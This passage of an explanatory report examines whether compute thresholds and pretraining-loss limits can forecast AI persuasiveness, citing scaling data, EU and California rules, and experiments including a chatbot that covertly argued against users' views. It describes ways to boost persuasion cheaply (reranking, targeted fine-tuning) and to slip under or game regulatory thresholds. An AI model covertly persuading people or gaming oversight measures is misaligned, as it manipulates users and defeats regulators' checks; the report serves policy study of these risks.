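3.50 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude, or 10^2.2 ≈ 160 times the compute.

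The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 160-fold increase would take three to four years. OpenAI released the more persuasive version after seven months, apparently without a larger pretraining run.

The figure of 160 is very sensitive to the slope.

| Slope used | Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed for 3.50 points |
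|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 | 160 times |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.07 | 1,900 times |
| High end of the 95% interval | 2.13 | 44 times |
| Uniformly tuned models only | 1.83 | 82 times |

For models post-trained by their developers, including GPT-4o, the data are compatible with a slope of zero. If the slope is zero, no amount of pretraining would close the gap.

The calculation also extends the trend far beyond the data. Multiplying GPT-4o's listed compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by 160 gives about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 13 times the estimate for the largest model in the study. Persuasion might level off long before compute reaches that amount.

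The effect of a simple instruction can be hard to predict. In two experiments, Chen and colleagues gave Grok 4 the same instruction to use facts and evidence. It raised the model's effect by 0.8 percentage points in August 2025 and by 3.3 in November. Chance or the change in the chatbots' task could explain the difference. The instruction made no clear difference on average across the four models in August, although it had been the most effective one in the study that produced the slope. A forecast that relies on one study's prompts and issues may therefore fail in another setting.

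### What a compute threshold misses

A regulator looking only at compute would see almost no difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, because the extra training between them was probably small compared with the model's total compute. Estimates of that total range from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o exceeds California's threshold, but both versions would probably be on the same side of any compute threshold.

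A compute threshold would also miss the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that, with reranking, became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Its pretraining took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 1/13 of the EU threshold and less than 1/130 of California's. Reranking added nothing to the model's own training compute. The reward model came from GPT-4o, which is above the EU threshold, but a regulator would notice this only by considering the whole system.

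Targeted training uses very little compute too. Liu and colleagues' buyer practised in about 31,000 negotiations, and the model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If each negotiation involved 10,000 tokens, which is probably generous, training would take

6 × 3 billion × 310 million ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Generating the text would add about a third, bringing the total to roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the EU threshold, yet the training greatly changed how the model bargained.

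The EU's rules for companies that modify someone else's model have the same weakness. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that threshold would be 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 35,000 times the estimate for the bargaining run.

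Crossing a threshold by itself also makes little difference to persuasion. On the fitted line for uniformly tuned models, a model at 10^25 FLOP moves people 7.8 points and one at 10^26 moves them 9.6. That 1.8-point difference is about half the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

### Algorithmic progress

A forecast based on compute also requires a good estimate of how much compute developers will use, and outsiders have often overestimated it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

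backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to fall below California's definition of a frontier model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are among the models below 10^26. If he is right, the threshold misses Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the contests with expert humans. Nesov also notes that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law, with a duty to publish a safety framework.

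Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU threshold. If these improvements helped persuasion as much as extra compute does, they would add

1.59 × log10(6) ≈ 1.2 points a year

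with no increase in compute. Nobody has tested whether they do. The AI Act's recital anticipates part of this problem by calling for adjustments to the threshold as algorithms improve. However, a lower threshold would also cover many more ordinary models.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Unlike a count of training operations, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute.

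The pace of pretraining progress can change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A forecast made in 2025 by extending the old trend would have badly underestimated this fall. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the acceleration may be weak evidence of how well the models predict arguments or conversations.

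Kaplan points out that pretraining loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

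General capability scores may not solve the problem for persuasion either. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the same index, 12 points below o3, but did far better than the o3-based research agent in OpenAI's codeword game. A regulator who ranked the two by the index would have expected the o3-based agent to do better.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a limit on pretraining loss would be worthwhile but incomplete. Companies could keep improving post-training and save up better algorithms to use once the limit was lifted. They could also manipulate the measure, since a model that never produced the letter Z, for example, would have infinite loss but could still be very capable. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. That could shift effort towards the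 part of training that seems to have produced the largest recent gain in persuasive skill.

### The case for compute thresholds

Legislators designed these thresholds for general risk, so missing some persuasive models does not make them useless. Compute thresholds also have a practical advantage over tests of persuasion, which cannot be run until a model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers plan and allocate compute in advance, so they can know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold.

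Pretraining scale still improves persuasion when post-training is the same. Larger models might also gain more from the same targeted training, as they did at one of the learning rates in the bargaining experiment. If that holds for persuasion, the most dangerous system would be a large model trained to persuade, and a compute threshold would probably cover it. But the evidence is mixed, since reranking helped the small Llama model more than the large one.

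A high threshold also spares small developers the cost of compliance. But the California Legislature (2025) acknowledged in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

These arguments support using compute to decide which models must be tested, but not to decide which are safe. The EU system partly works this way. When a model crosses the compute threshold, developers who signed the Code assess its risks, including manipulation, and the results determine what safeguards it needs.

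### Testing after each change in post-training

The most direct alternative is to measure persuasion again whenever post-training changes a model substantially. This would be fairly cheap. Suppose, as before, that people's answers vary by a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / d² ≈ 6,270 / d²

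conversations with each version of the model. A 3.5-point difference would take about 510 conversations per version. At nine minutes each, that is around 150 hours of participants' time for the two versions together. A 1-point difference would take about 1,900 hours, which is still affordable for a large developer.

Several small updates could each go undetected and still add up to a large change. Developers could reduce this problem by comparing each new version with the same earlier version, not only with the previous one.

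Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 shows how a rule could combine compute and post-training. It called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. A fourfold increase in compute adds only about 1 point of persuasion on the general trend. But the two versions of GPT-4o were seven months apart, so a rule like this could have called for a new test because of the time elapsed. Anthropic's policy did not set a threshold for persuasion, so Anthropic would have had to add that test.

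### Testing with targeted training applied

A test of the released model may still underestimate what others could do with it. Evaluators could give the model an effective persuasion prompt, add reranking, and fine-tune it on successful arguments before measuring its effect on people. OpenAI did something similar for biology and cybersecurity in 2025. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in both areas, to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve.

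This kind of test matters most for open models, because outsiders can retrain them freely and the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies. It seems less important for commercial models, since reranking added under 1 point to their persuasive effect. But reranking is only one method, and reinforcement learning on people's measured opinions could have a larger effect.

A negative result could also be out of date within a month if someone found a better training method. Evaluators would need to retest old open models as methods improved, even if the models had not changed.

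### Tracking who can fine-tune open models

Regulators could also try to track who has the means to turn an open model into a specialised persuader. Monitoring large computing clusters would not help much, because a single high-end AI chip could perform the roughly 7 × 10^18 operations in the bargaining example in less than a day.

backslashN worries that Anthropic's low training compute is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. For persuasion, the requirement already seems low, at least for matching the leading models of 2024.

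Data may be easier to track than compute, since few organisations have enough conversations with measured changes of opinion to train a reward model for reranking. When the reward model is a fine-tuned commercial model, as in the 2025 experiments, the company selling the fine-tuning could also check who is training the model and on what data. These checks would stop working if an open model could score replies equally well. Researchers could test this by repeating the reranking experiment with an open model in place of GPT-4o.

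### From persuasive ability to harm

Even an accurate forecast of persuasive ability would not predict harm. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

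The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

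The experiment doesn't show that covert arguments are inherently weak. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so its users may have read far fewer arguments than people in the open conversation. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had more influence, though it would have been easier to notice. The experiment also covered only one policy.

A simple calculation shows why exposure matters so much:

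lasting change in average opinion ≈ share of people reached × initial effect × share of the effect that lasts.

In the 2026 contests, AI initially shifted opinion by 12.9 points, and about 15% of that effect lasted. If 5% of a population (an assumed figure) had such a conversation with AI, average opinion would shift by about 0.10 points in the long run. Making the AI 3.5 points more persuasive would raise this to about 0.12, while reaching twice as many people would raise it to 0.19. In this example, a realistic improvement in the model matters less than doubling its audience.

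Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models, so he expects large effects would be visible by now. This is reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect, but a shift of a tenth of a point would be almost impossible to detect in election results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks persuasive ability may be difficult to turn into real influence. He separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A rise in measured persuasion could therefore be harmless if it came from accurate information, although in the 2025 experiments the most persuasive settings were often less accurate.

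Exposure to AI persuasion could still grow. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

Some harms also need only one successful conversation. In the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable lasting influence, but the participants had already given the money away. A scammer could profit from an effect that lasts only a few minutes.
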